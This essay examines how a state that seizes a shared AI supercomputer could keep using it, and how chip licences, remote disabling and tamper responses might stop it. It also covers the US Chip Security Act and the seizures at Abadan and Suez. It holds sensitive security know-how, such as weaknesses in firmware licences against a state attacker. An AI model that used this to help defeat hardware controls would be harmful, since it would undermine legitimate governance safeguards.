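*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, growing by a factor of about 2.5 each year. The study covered more than 500 machines from 2019 to 2025.

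A newer estimate, published by Epoch AI in June 2026, shows faster growth. The capacity of the largest single AI data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. The trend is based on only ten record-holders, and Epoch AI inferred most of their capacities from satellite images, permits and company statements. When it varied the data at random to allow for errors, growth ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year. Data centres also don't correspond exactly to clusters, because an owner can divide one site among several jobs or link several sites for one job.

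If the leader doubles in size every d months, a cluster that started level with it and never grew would have this share of the leader's size after t months:

share = 2^(−t/d)

The table also shows what happens if the frozen cluster loses 9% of its chips a year, the high attrition rate.

| Time since seizure | Leader doubles every 9 months | Same, with 9% attrition | Leader doubles every 7 months | Same, with 9% attrition |
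|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 40% | 36% | 30% | 28% |
| 2 years | 16% | 13% | 9% | 8% |
| 3 years | 6% | 5% | 3% | 2% |

Chip failures have little effect on how fast a seized cluster falls behind. At the nine-month doubling rate, a cluster that loses 9% of its chips a year falls as far behind in 12 months as an undamaged one does in 13. Perfect maintenance would therefore delay the host's decline by only about five weeks a year.

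Smuggling would not help much either. The example cluster of 100,000 accelerators needs at most 9,000 replacements a year to stay the same size, but to keep pace with a leader that grows 2.5-fold a year, it would need another 150,000 chips in the first year and 375,000 in the second, or somewhat fewer if they were newer models. Smugglers brought an estimated 280,000 chips into all of China in 2025.

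The real decline would be less smooth than the table shows, because the largest cluster's computing power rises in jumps. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2, in Tennessee, to reach the computing power of about 1.1 million H100s in July 2026, and expected no site to be meaningfully larger until the second half of 2027. A cluster of that size seized in July 2026 could therefore have stayed level with the leader for over a year. But Meta's Hyperion site should have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, which would leave the seized cluster with about 30% of Hyperion's computing power.

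Few shared clusters would be as large as the leading cluster when seized. Epoch AI projected that OpenAI's Stargate site in the UAE would have about 250,000 H100-equivalents by December 2026, less than a quarter of Colossus 2's capacity. A cluster that stayed that size would have about 7% of Hyperion's planned capacity in January 2028.

### How long do chip designs stay at the frontier?

The chips developers choose for training are another guide to how quickly a cluster becomes outdated. Epoch AI measured the "frontier lifespan" of each chip design, the time from its release to the publication of the last known frontier model trained on it. It counted a model as frontier if, when published, it was among the ten largest by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train it.

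The five designs from Nvidia's V100 onwards had a median lifespan of 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. Seven older designs had a median lifespan of 2.6 years.

Epoch AI matched 149 frontier models to the 14 commercial chip designs used to train them. It then excluded any design used to train a frontier model in the previous seven months, because developers might use it again. Among newer chips, 95% of the gaps between successive frontier models trained on the same design were seven months or less.

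Five designs are a small sample, and leaving out chips still in use may have removed some of the longest lifespans. Epoch AI also could not identify the chips used to train some models, and nine of those models might have affected the result. But developers usually publish a model weeks or months after they finish training it, so the true lifespans are slightly shorter.

A seized cluster would probably not last 3.9 years at the frontier. The count starts when a design goes on sale, so if the chips had been on the market for two years before the seizure, the median would leave 1.9 years. Developers also presumably kept buying more of the same design during its life, which a host cut off from new chips could not do. At the nine-month rate, a fixed batch of chips would fall to about 3% of the leader's size in 3.9 years, which is unlikely to be enough for one of the ten largest models.

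Chip designs can stay in use longer outside the frontier. When Epoch AI repeated the analysis for all "notable" models, a much broader group, one design stayed in use for 6.5 years. The median was only 2.1 years, however, because the broader analysis included many less popular chips that developers soon abandoned.

### When do old chips stop earning money?

Investors have a related debate about how long a working chip is worth running. Companies depreciate equipment, meaning they spread its cost over its expected useful life, and large cloud companies commonly assume five or six years for AI chips. In *Lifespan of AI Chips*, Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, put the real figure at one to three years. He was concerned that slow depreciation makes AI companies look more profitable than they are. If Microsoft spends $40 billion a year on hardware that lasts three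 years, each year's purchases cost about $13 billion annually, but depreciating them over six years halves that figure on paper.

Kshirsagar makes a better case that chips become obsolete than that they wear out. Nvidia's GB200 runs trained models four to five times as fast as the H100, so a company with three-year-old chips may be unable to match a competitor's prices even though its chips still work. His evidence for physical wear was the unnamed Google architect's three-year limit, which the records from Titan contradict.

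Nvidia answered that old chips move to less demanding customers, who use them to run finished models or for scientific computing. Kshirsagar replied in Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* that there were too few such customers to absorb Nvidia's sales, which exceeded $115 billion a year for data centres alone. He also argued that a building with limited power would eventually do better to replace old chips, because new ones earn more from each kilowatt. He cited rental prices as evidence of weak demand. The price of an hour on an H100 had fallen from over $8 to $2.10 by December 2025, and an hour on an A100 cost $1.35. He thought these prices barely covered running costs.

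*How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) estimates that an A100 costs about $0.40 an hour to run, including space in a data centre. On that estimate, even the rents Kshirsagar cited were more than three times the running cost. Zeoli also notes that Google Cloud retired its last P100s nine years after the chip's launch and Microsoft's Azure retired its V100s after eight, and that neither company retired them because they had stopped working.

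Rents then rose, which counts against Kshirsagar's argument because he had proposed rents as a test of it. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and that some customers renewed contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reports that CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, signed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029. By October 2026, H100s were renting for $2.74 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

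A few weeks later the market turned again, and The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply. A Chinese news story, 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), reports that multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips fell by 30–40% within weeks. It attributes the fall partly to new American export controls, which left more chips on the US market, and partly to higher borrowing costs and delays in building data centres. Elon Musk said rents for large training clusters were still rising.

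The price of renting a chip evidently depends on shortages and gluts as well as on the chip's age, so it is a poor measure of how long a cluster stays useful.

### Would the host care that its chips were uneconomic?

A company calls an old chip uneconomic when a new one would earn more from the same electricity and floor space. A host under a cut-off cannot buy new chips, so the more effective the cut-off is, the more reason the host has to keep its old ones running.

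The host would also have paid nothing for the seized accelerators. At $0.40 an hour each, running 100,000 of them all year costs about $350 million. Most of that is for space in a data centre, and the host would already have the building. Renting 100,000 H100s for a year at the October 2026 price would cost $2.4 billion, and suppliers might refuse to rent to a government that had just seized a cluster.

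Old chips could become a burden if electricity were very scarce or if the host found another source of efficient chips. Otherwise, a government that values the cluster for its army or scientists has little reason to switch it off just because a cloud company would.

### Can better algorithms make up for old chips?

The same chips can do more each year as researchers find better ways to train and run models. Epoch AI estimates that new training techniques and better data make models about three times cheaper to develop each year. Its example is DeepSeek v3, the best openly available model of its kind at its release. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained it with a tenth of the computing that Meta's Llama 3 had needed.

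If a host had access to every such improvement and lost 9% of its chips a year, it would have about five-sixths of them left after two years. Each would train models nine times as efficiently, so the cluster's effective training capacity would be about 7.5 times what it was on the day of the seizure. Its rivals would have the same algorithms and far more chips, so the cluster would still have only 13% of the leader's capacity.

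The host would probably get less than this. Leading American companies keep many of their methods secret, though DeepSeek and others publish theirs. Some new methods also rely on low-precision arithmetic that older chips don't support.

Running models has become more efficient too. Nvidia's finance chief said in the *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that GB300 systems produced 2.7 times as much output as six months before. This figure comes from the manufacturer and describes a recent product, and improvements are presumably easiest to find when a chip is new. A host that seized such a system early could miss many of these improvements unless it obtained the updated software.

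Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that demand for models with downloadable weights extends the useful life of older GPUs. Ornn sells data on GPU prices, so it has an interest in the subject, but its argument applies well to a host that relied on such models.

### When does falling behind matter?

Falling behind would matter most if the host wanted to keep training models as large as anyone's. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, faster than the largest data centres have grown. At that rate, a cluster that could match the largest training run in three months when it was seized would need 15 months to match the largest run a year later, and more than six years to match the largest run a year after that. Within about a year, a cut-off could therefore leave the host unable to keep up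 with the largest training runs, even if no chip ever failed.

If the leading cluster's size doubles every nine months, a seized cluster that began at the same size would fall to 63% of it over a six-month training run, but the run would still finish on schedule. The resulting model would be less impressive beside newer ones, which matters if the host wants to sell it, but much less if the host wants a capability it previously lacked.

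Relative size also doesn't matter for many scientific jobs. A cluster that can simulate a new material or forecast the weather in an hour will still take an hour after someone else builds a machine ten times larger. The same is true of running a copied model, as long as the host needs a fixed amount of work from it.

Even governments that compete in AI build clusters far smaller than the largest. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. A seized cluster that started level with the leader would take nearly three years to fall that far behind at the nine-month rate, or a little over two at the seven-month rate. Horinger's small relative size did not make it pointless to build, though China also has other clusters and a chip industry, so it does not rely on Horinger alone to keep up.

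In military use, how much falling behind matters depends on the task and the opponent. Planning supply routes or analysing intercepted messages may need only a fixed amount of computing. In cyber conflict, the host's ageing models might have to find weaknesses in software that an opponent has already checked with newer ones, so falling behind could be a serious disadvantage. But if the opponent is a neighbour with no large cluster of its own and no ally willing to lend it one, even a machine with 7% of the leader's capacity would be a considerable advantage.

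## Could chips be designed to stop working after a seizure?

Chip makers could deliberately make a host dependent on outsiders by building chips that need regular permission to run. Only the holder of a secret key could give that permission, so the host couldn't get it from a smuggler or rival supplier. The host's need for foreign parts, engineers and fuel is unintended, and it shrinks whenever someone finds a substitute, such as a workshop in Shenzhen that can repair GPUs or a dealer in smuggled chips.

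Such chips would stop working long before ordinary chips wear out. At a 9% annual attrition rate, a cluster without spare parts would do as much work over its lifetime as the full cluster does in 11 years. If its chips stopped after a month, it would do less than 1% of that work. This assumes the host cannot remove the need for permission, but a state that has the chips in its own building has plenty of time and money to try.

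### How does an operating licence work?

An operating licence is a cryptographic permission that a chip needs to run at full speed, and it expires unless someone renews it. Researchers call this "offline licensing" because the chip needs no internet connection and the permission can arrive as a file. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a simple version that a chip maker could deliver as a firmware update. He was mainly concerned with smuggling and dangerous AI training, but he notes that stolen chips would not work for long.

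The design relies on digital signatures. The issuer of the licences keeps a private key secret, and the chip's firmware holds a matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot produce one. The process has five steps:

1. The cluster's operator sends the issuer a list of its chips' identity numbers and asks for licences.
2. For each chip, the issuer signs a small file that gives the chip's identity, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a processor's work.
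3. When the chip starts up, it checks the signature, the identity and whether the licence number is higher than any it has used before. If a check fails, the chip refuses to compute.
4. The chip records the licence number, so that nobody can use the same licence twice, and adds the allowance to an internal meter.
5. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

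Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. An H100 runs at roughly 1.7 billion cycles a second, so the licence would last about a week:

10¹⁵ ÷ (1.7 × 10⁹) = 588,000 seconds = 6.8 days

Petrie's chips stop completely when the allowance runs out. A design that only slowed them down would do less harm if a licence expired by mistake, but it would leave the host with more computing power. If unlicensed chips ran at a tenth of their normal speed, a seized cluster of 100,000 chips would keep the output of 10,000 for as long as the hardware lasted.

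In this design, a chip also loses the rest of its current allowance when it is switched off. The host therefore could not save the allowance for later, and partners could erase it if they were able to cut the building's electricity. Ordinary faults would also be more disruptive for the host, because every chip in a rebooted server would need a new licence.

### How long should a licence last?

Suppose each chip holds one licence that lasts for a time T, and the issuer stops sending new ones on the day of the seizure. The host then gets at most T of full use. It gets the full T only if it seizes the cluster just after a renewal, which a host that had planned ahead would presumably do.

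The partners could remove that advantage by staggering the renewals. If one-month licences expired evenly through the month, about 3,300 of the 100,000 chips would stop each day after a seizure. The cluster would do half a month's work in total, whichever day the host seized it.

Both results assume that the chips have no spare licences. Petrie wants each chip to store several, so that a late renewal does not interrupt lawful work. With s unused licences stored, the host's limit rises from T to (1 + s) × T. He suggests that the issuer require proof that a chip has used its earlier licences before granting more, to stop operators from hoarding them.

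A short licence gives better security, but it leaves less time to fix a problem with renewals. The table shows the trade-off if each chip receives its next licence when a quarter of the current one is left:

| Licence | Full use left to the host, at most | Same, with early renewal | Longest delay that stops no chips | Licences issued per year for 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 7 days | 9 days | 42 hours | 5.2 million |
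| One month | 30 days | 38 days | 7.5 days | 1.2 million |
| One year | 12 months | 15 months | 3 months | 100,000 |

Of one-week, one-month and one-year licences, one-month licences look like the best compromise. They would end a six-month training run early and still give the issuer a week to repair its systems. With one-week licences, a fault at the issuer on a Friday evening could stop the whole cluster before Monday. One-year licences would rarely cause accidental shutdowns, but the host could finish two six-month training runs before the chips stopped. Even one-month licences would not help against a host that needs only a few days, for example to search an enemy's software for weaknesses with a model it has already copied.

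Accidental shutdowns do happen with ordinary software licences, as the lapsed GPU licences on Lablup's South Korean cluster showed.

The chip's memory may also rule out very short licences. The safest place to record used licences is memory that the chip can write only once, and Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of spare bits of this memory. If each licence used one bit, 100 bits would run out in under two years with weekly licences, but would last more than eight years with monthly ones. The chip could instead send the issuer a new random request each time it needed permission, but this would complicate the system.

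### Could the owners disable the chips remotely?

With remote disabling, the chips run until they receive an order to stop, so the owners do not have to keep renewing a licence, and a fault at their end does not stop the chips. But a host that expects the order can block it by disconnecting the cluster from the outside world. A licence does not have this weakness, because disconnected chips stop working when it expires.

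Remote disabling would be most useful in the first minutes of a seizure, before the host had secured the network. If the chips also needed a licence to run, the owners could remotely cancel whatever allowance remained. If the order got through in time, this would cut the time the host could use the chips from weeks to almost nothing.

A tamper response is a mechanism that reacts when someone interferes with the hardware. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and controls what the chip may do, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. The enclosure would not react to the seizure itself, so a host that did not tamper with the hardware could keep using it. A tamper response is therefore mainly useful for protecting a licence or some other control.

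Unlike with the other methods, a false alarm would destroy the chip permanently. If 1% of the enclosures went off by mistake each year, a cluster of 100,000 chips would lose 1,000 a year, which would double the low attrition rate. Technicians might also be unable to repair a board without setting off the enclosure. That would inconvenience the owners, but after a seizure it would also keep independent workshops from repairing the host's boards.

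| Method | What stops the chips | If the host cuts the link abroad | Result of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating licence | Partners withhold the next permission | Chips stop when the allowance runs out | Work stops until a new licence arrives |
| Remote disabling | Partners send an order | Chips keep running | Work stops until partners reverse the order |
| Tamper response | Someone interferes with the hardware | No effect | The chip is lost |

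### Who would hold a shared switch?

States that own a cluster together would have to decide which of them could stop it. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes a joint project that would give kill switches to the leaders of all nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States, partly to make the project more attractive to Washington and partly because electricity is generally cheaper there.

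MacAskill's switches are meant to guard against the United States, which would have 52% of the votes and half the machines. He worries that it might take full control of the data centres once the project had created AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Dividing the model's encrypted weights among the founding members would also guard against this, since nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the members agreed.

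MacAskill does not say whether one leader could use the switch alone. If one could, any of the nine could stop the project by mistake, in anger or as blackmail. If each had a 1% chance per year of doing this, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would do it in a given year would be 1 − 0.99⁹, or 8.6%. If the switch needed two leaders, the chance would fall to about 0.3%. But if it needed all nine, the United States could block its use.

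Operating licences could apply the same principle without a switch. Petrie suggests that a chip could require signatures from several regulators, perhaps two-thirds of an approved group. With nine members, each licence would need six signatures, so any four members could stop a seized cluster by refusing to sign. The host would need five other members to sign with it. Because licences apply to individual chips, the members could refuse them for the seized site and keep the project's other clusters running.

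MacAskill thinks it plausible that the United States would not accept kill switches. In a footnote, Forethought offers a milder version, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founding member owns a fixed fraction of the GPUs and can destroy only its own. MacAskill gives the eight other founders 15% of the project's equity between them. If they owned GPUs in the same proportion, they could destroy only 15% of the machines, which would barely reduce the computing power of a seized American site. They would need to own a large share of the GPUs on American soil for the threat to matter.

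The United States would also have an advantage in controlling the chips. A chip accepts only firmware signed by its manufacturer, and American law binds Nvidia and most of its main competitors. A licence that would stop any other host from using seized chips might therefore fail to stop the United States, the member MacAskill most wants to restrain, unless the project bought its chips from a company outside American control or gave other members a say over the firmware.

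A more ambitious proposal would make shared switches part of a system of deterrence among several states. It extends Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the idea that states will deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that attempts it. An international organisation would concentrate most of the world's leading computing capacity in a few secure facilities and could restrict access to the machines and models it controlled. Each member state could also act against dangerous AI development, first through collective off-switches and, in an extreme case, by intervening alone.

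This regime would give a host's neighbours more than one way to respond, so they could still act if a chip-level switch failed. But it would also make each facility far more valuable to seize. If ten sites held most of the world's leading capacity, a host that took one and removed its switch would immediately become a major AI power. The regime would then have to rely on sabotage or force, which a shared switch is supposed to make unnecessary.

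### A precedent for centrifuges in Iran

Nuclear experts considered a similar safeguard in the 2000s, when Iran was building plants to enrich uranium. Such plants use centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at very high speed and can produce either fuel for a power station or material for a bomb. Geoffrey Forden, a physicist and former UN weapons inspector, and John Thomson, a former British ambassador to the United Nations, proposed that Iran and other countries jointly own an enrichment plant in Iran.

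The danger was that Iran would seize the plant after its partners had built it up. To guard against this, Forden and Thomson's plan included a way to disable the centrifuges, which would have left Iran with the building but not a working plant. Unlike the 1946 plan, this safeguard did not require the other partners to have matching plants at home.

Nobody built the plant, and the 2015 nuclear agreement let Iran keep its own centrifuges under international inspection. The proposal therefore provides no evidence about whether the disabling mechanism would have worked or deterred Iran.

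The same safeguard might be more effective for an AI cluster. Iran already knew how to make centrifuges, so it could have slowly replaced disabled ones, but hardly any host could make a modern accelerator. In both cases, though, the host would keep what the facility had already produced, such as enriched uranium in a storeroom or a trained model copied elsewhere.

### How soon could chip makers build this?

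Estimates differ mostly because they describe different mechanisms:

| Source | Mechanism | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Petrie | Licence added through firmware | 3 months for a proof of concept, 6 for a sturdier version and 12 for deployment in the best case |
| Petrie | Licence built into new hardware | 2 to 4 years |
| Scher and Thiergart | One version of a secure processor added to existing chips | Less than 2 years to design and test |
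| Ansari | Hardware that measures and limits a chip's computing | 18 months to 4 years of development, then 4 more for widespread use |

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adopts the last estimate from earlier work by Aarne and colleagues. He reviewed 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and concluded that those most needed to verify a treaty, including enforcement built into chips, were also the least mature. He classes on-chip metering as technically plausible but lacking a working prototype.

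A shared cluster might not have to wait until suitable chips are in widespread use. That takes four more years because companies have to replace the chips they already own, but partners building a new cluster could buy the first batch. They would still wait 18 months to four years, while the largest clusters double in size every seven to nine months.

Security circuits need not take up much of a chip. Ansari describes a later design by Petrie that scatters 10,000 small security blocks across a chip. Each block can switch off the circuits around it and has fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would add at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5%, to the H100's 80 billion. Another approach puts the controls in one separate processor. That processor is easier to protect with an enclosure, but a fault in it could stop the chip, and nobody has published how much this approach would slow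 the chip down.

For chips already in use, Petrie's firmware is the only quick option in the table. According to Nvidia's public description, the H100 checks whether firmware is genuine and blocks a return to older versions, two of the features his design needs most. It is unclear whether the H100 has enough secure memory to keep a record of used licences. The owners would also have to install the update before a seizure, since the host would have no reason to install it afterwards.

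### Would the protection hold against a state?

Firmware licences on current chips are very unlikely to withstand an attack by a state. Petrie acknowledges that his design is vulnerable to physical attack unless the hardware is changed. He is somewhat reassured that such attacks would probably require expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. These obstacles are a reasonable defence against a smuggler, but a government that had seized a cluster worth billions could afford the equipment and employ specialists for years.

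Scher and Thiergart likewise warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists protection against tampering by powerful attackers, potentially including states, among the open problems. The paper drew on a workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy.

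Some of the reassuring arguments in this literature do not apply to a seizure. Ansari argues that governance hardware need not be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence, as with the seals and cameras of nuclear inspectors. This makes sense for a treaty, because the risk of discovery deters a state that wants to cheat secretly, but it would not deter a host that has openly sent soldiers into a data centre. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical inspection can often substitute for technology that is not ready, but the host could expel the inspectors on the first day of a seizure.

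A protection that eventually fails could still be worth having. If the host had to unlock each chip separately and could manage 50 a day, unlocking 100,000 would take about five and a half years. But if it found a method that worked on every chip at once, the protection would be lost almost immediately. The partners would not know in advance which would happen.

Even a temporary stoppage would set the host back. If a cluster matched the world's largest when its chips stopped, and the host needed a year to restart them, the cluster would then be about 40% of the leader's size, assuming the largest cluster's size doubles every nine months. A host that had seized the cluster for an urgent military purpose might miss its opportunity altogether, but a host that wanted the machines for the next decade could tolerate losing a year.

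### Why might hosts and companies object?

The strongest political objection to licences is that whoever issues them gains power over every host. A government that could stop a foreign cluster after a seizure could also stop it during a trade dispute, or threaten to. This could be worse for the host than depending on imported chips, because a country that loses its supplier of new chips can at least keep using the ones it has.

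Requiring several signatures would reduce this power. If six of nine members had to sign each licence, no single member could stop a cluster by refusing, though any four acting together still could. Petrie adds that chip makers should probably not decide who gets a licence, because they have commercial interests. The partners could also write down in advance the conditions for refusing a licence. A small host might still doubt that the larger members would follow the rules, and requiring several signatures would not help if those members usually voted together.

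Another objection is that a fault or a hacker could trigger a shutdown and stop lawful work. In an August 2025 company blog post, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that Nvidia's GPUs do not have kill switches and should not have them. He argued that kill switches would help hackers and create a single point of failure in systems that hospitals and other essential services rely on.

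The risk of hacking is a serious argument against remote disabling, since anyone who learned to imitate the owner's order could stop every chip that accepted it. It is a weaker argument against a licence, because the chip does not have to accept shutdown orders from outside. A hacker who attacked the issuer could delay renewals, but with monthly licences the issuer would have about a week to recover before any chip stopped. The partners could also keep hospitals and other essential services off the cluster, which would be easier than keeping them off every GPU that Nvidia sells.

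Hosts could also refuse to buy such chips. Bloomberg's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025) reported that Beijing had summoned Nvidia's representatives to discuss American efforts on location tracking and other alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia sold in China. A government that summons a chipmaker over tracking would presumably react more strongly to a chip that foreigners could shut down.

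But most possible hosts, unlike China, have no chip makers of their own. Hancock (2026), in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk*, describes how closely the plans of the UAE and Saudi Arabia depend on Nvidia. The UAE's 1-gigawatt Stargate cluster will use Nvidia's GB300 systems, and the Saudi company Humain says it plans to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. If Washington offered these countries only licensed chips, they might well accept them. Petrie, and O'Gara and colleagues, both suggest that such controls could let companies sell to customers who would otherwise face export restrictions. The offer would become less attractive if Chinese chips improved, because a host could then buy a somewhat slower machine that Washington could not switch off.

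### What would the Chip Security Act require?

The US Congress is considering a much milder measure, the Chip Security Act, which is about tracking chips. Introduced in May 2025, it would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that helps to show whether someone has diverted them to a forbidden destination. Reuters reported that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist who co-sponsored the bill, had originally planned rules that would also prevent chips from starting up without a proper licence.

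*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Under that version, the Commerce Department would choose the required mechanism, which could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic inspections. The department would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Rehman, who has no legal training, sensibly objects that an operator could prepare for inspections held at predictable times.

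The strictest option is a signal from the chip itself. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method using "landmark servers" in known places. A server sends a message to the chip, which replies with cryptographic proof of its identity, and the time taken limits how far away the chip can be. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away.

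The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that prototypes already work on H100s and complains that trade associations want the technology proven at global scale before the government can require it. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that, according to Foster, Nvidia's representatives told him they could track chips, though never in writing. Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm this.

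Nvidia offers a voluntary tracking tool called Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips across different data centres. Nvidia says the tool does not allow remote control of the hardware, Parameter reports. When Nvidia announced the tool in December 2025, it would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). On 3 December 2026, chief executive Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia had deployed Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). He did not offer to build chips that the company or a government could switch off.

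In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add three chip measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays a Politico report from 3 December that the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee had backed adding a slate of chip bills to the defence bill. His support gives the Chip Security Act a better chance of passing, but it was not yet law in early December.

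Even if the Act passes, tracking alone would not stop a seized cluster. The chips would still be in the building where their owners had installed them, so a location check would find nothing wrong. The Act could make a cut-off more effective, however, because if a host replaced its broken chips with smuggled ones and connected them to an outside network, their signals might reveal where they had gone.

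## What happened when other facilities were seized or cut off?

No government appears to have seized a large AI cluster and then lost its suppliers. But governments have seized many other assets that depended on foreigners, including a refinery, a canal and several hundred airliners. Outsiders often predicted that the new owner would soon be unable to use them. Some of these predictions were wrong, and at least one facility stopped mainly for a different reason than predicted.

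A seized facility can stop because its new owner cannot run it, or because nobody will buy what it makes. A loss of customers is weak evidence about whether a cut-off would disable a cluster, because a host that wanted the cluster for its own army or scientists would not need customers.

A facility's dependence on outside support can deter a government from seizing it only if the government knows about that dependence beforehand.

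### Did Abadan stop for lack of engineers or lack of customers?

In early 1951, the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, now BP, ran Iran's oil industry, including a giant refinery at Abadan. Iran nationalised the industry at the start of May. *If I deserve it, it should be paid to me* (Jefroudi, 2017) recounts that the British staff refused to work for the new National Iranian Oil Company and all the tankers left Abadan. According to Time's *Darkness in Abadan*, 3,500 British oilmen had worked there. The last 322 technicians left on a British cruiser in October.

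Iran's oil exports had fallen to zero by September, according to *The Collapse Narrative* (2019), a history of the coup that removed Iran's government two years later. The exports stopped before the last technicians left, but many of the British had probably gone by then, so the order of events does not show which loss mattered more.

The CIA's *The Iranian Petroleum Situation* (1953) indicates that Iran was making enough fuel for its own needs but practically no lubricants. An American company had agreed to send consultants to help run the lubricants plant, but British displeasure delayed their departure. Iran had therefore lost some technical ability, but not enough to leave the country without fuel.

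The refinery also held up fairly well while idle. A February 1952 newspaper editorial, reproduced in The Mossadegh Project's *Insult-Free* (2014), reported that a World Bank mission had found the oilfields and the refinery in reasonably good condition. Two years later, technicians from London inspected the Abadan refinery. Persian sources said that the technicians found it in better condition than they had expected, and that restarting it would cost £25 million, according to The Press' *Persian Oil Again* (1954).

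Finding buyers was much harder. The big oil companies controlled the world's tankers and could pump more oil elsewhere, and by early 1952 the oil market had recovered from the loss of Iran. The US State Department's intelligence estimate *Probable Developments in Iran Through 1953* predicted that Iran would sell little oil in the coming year because the Soviet bloc was short of tankers, small Western companies would struggle to charter any, and the large companies would not deal with Iran until it settled the dispute. It did not list an inability to produce oil as an obstacle.

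Historians give different weight to the two causes. History Today's *The Iranian Oil Fields are Nationalised* blames both the departure of the British operators and the international oil companies. A book review in Informed Comment (2024) says that running the industry without foreign technicians was a major challenge, but that finding export markets was even more complicated. Nobody found out whether Iranian crews could have run Abadan at full output, because Iran couldn't sell that much oil.

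Staffing records suggest that Iran needed some foreign experts, but perhaps far fewer than it had lost. In 1949, foreigners held 3,095 of the industry's 7,438 salaried jobs, according to Jefroudi, and most of the Iranians on salaries did clerical work. The consortium of Western companies that took over after the coup had only 510 foreign staff in 1957, about a sixth as many. But the consortium also had tankers and customers, and could call on its member companies for help.

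Iran's parliament knew that the oil industry depended on foreign experts and existing customers. The nationalisation law provided for sending students abroad and replacing the experts gradually, and it promised the customers the same quantities of oil as before. The government seems to have expected to keep both while it took the property. A believable warning that it would lose both at once might have made it hesitate.

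The cut-off did not get the refinery back. The American estimate was that Mohammed Mossadegh's government would last through the year and export enough other goods to pay for essential imports. The government fell in August 1953 in a coup organised by the CIA and British intelligence.

### Why did the Suez Canal keep working?

Egypt nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal in July 1956. The canal needed pilots to board each ship and guide it through, and many of them were foreigners. Time magazine later wrote that European critics had predicted untrained Egyptians would never manage the job.

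Time's *Nasser Reacts* reports that 93 pilots walked out at midnight on Friday 14 September, leaving Egypt with 65, of whom only 33 had experience of the canal. Egypt had lost 59% of its pilots, but at 2:30 that morning a convoy of 13 ships left Port Said with Egyptian pilots.

More pilots soon arrived. Egyptian recruiters had already been looking for candidates on the Kiel Canal and other German waterways, according to Time. British Movietone News' newsreel *Canal Zone*, released on 20 September 1956, shows the first Soviet recruits.

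Traffic on the Suez Canal may have dipped at first, since a newsreel record dated 18 September describes it as reduced (Learning on Screen, 1956). But in May 1958, the MP Emrys Hughes told the House of Commons that more ships were using the canal than when the pilots left (Hansard, 1958). Hughes was attacking the British government's policy, but later figures support his claim. About six years after nationalisation, 18,518 ships passed through in a year, and Egypt had widened and deepened the canal.

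The Suez Canal did close for several months, but the cause was the war that Britain, France and Israel began in October 1956. *Egypt begins to reopen the Suez Canal after crisis* (2010) describes how Egyptian and UN workers spent weeks clearing wreckage before larger ships could pass.

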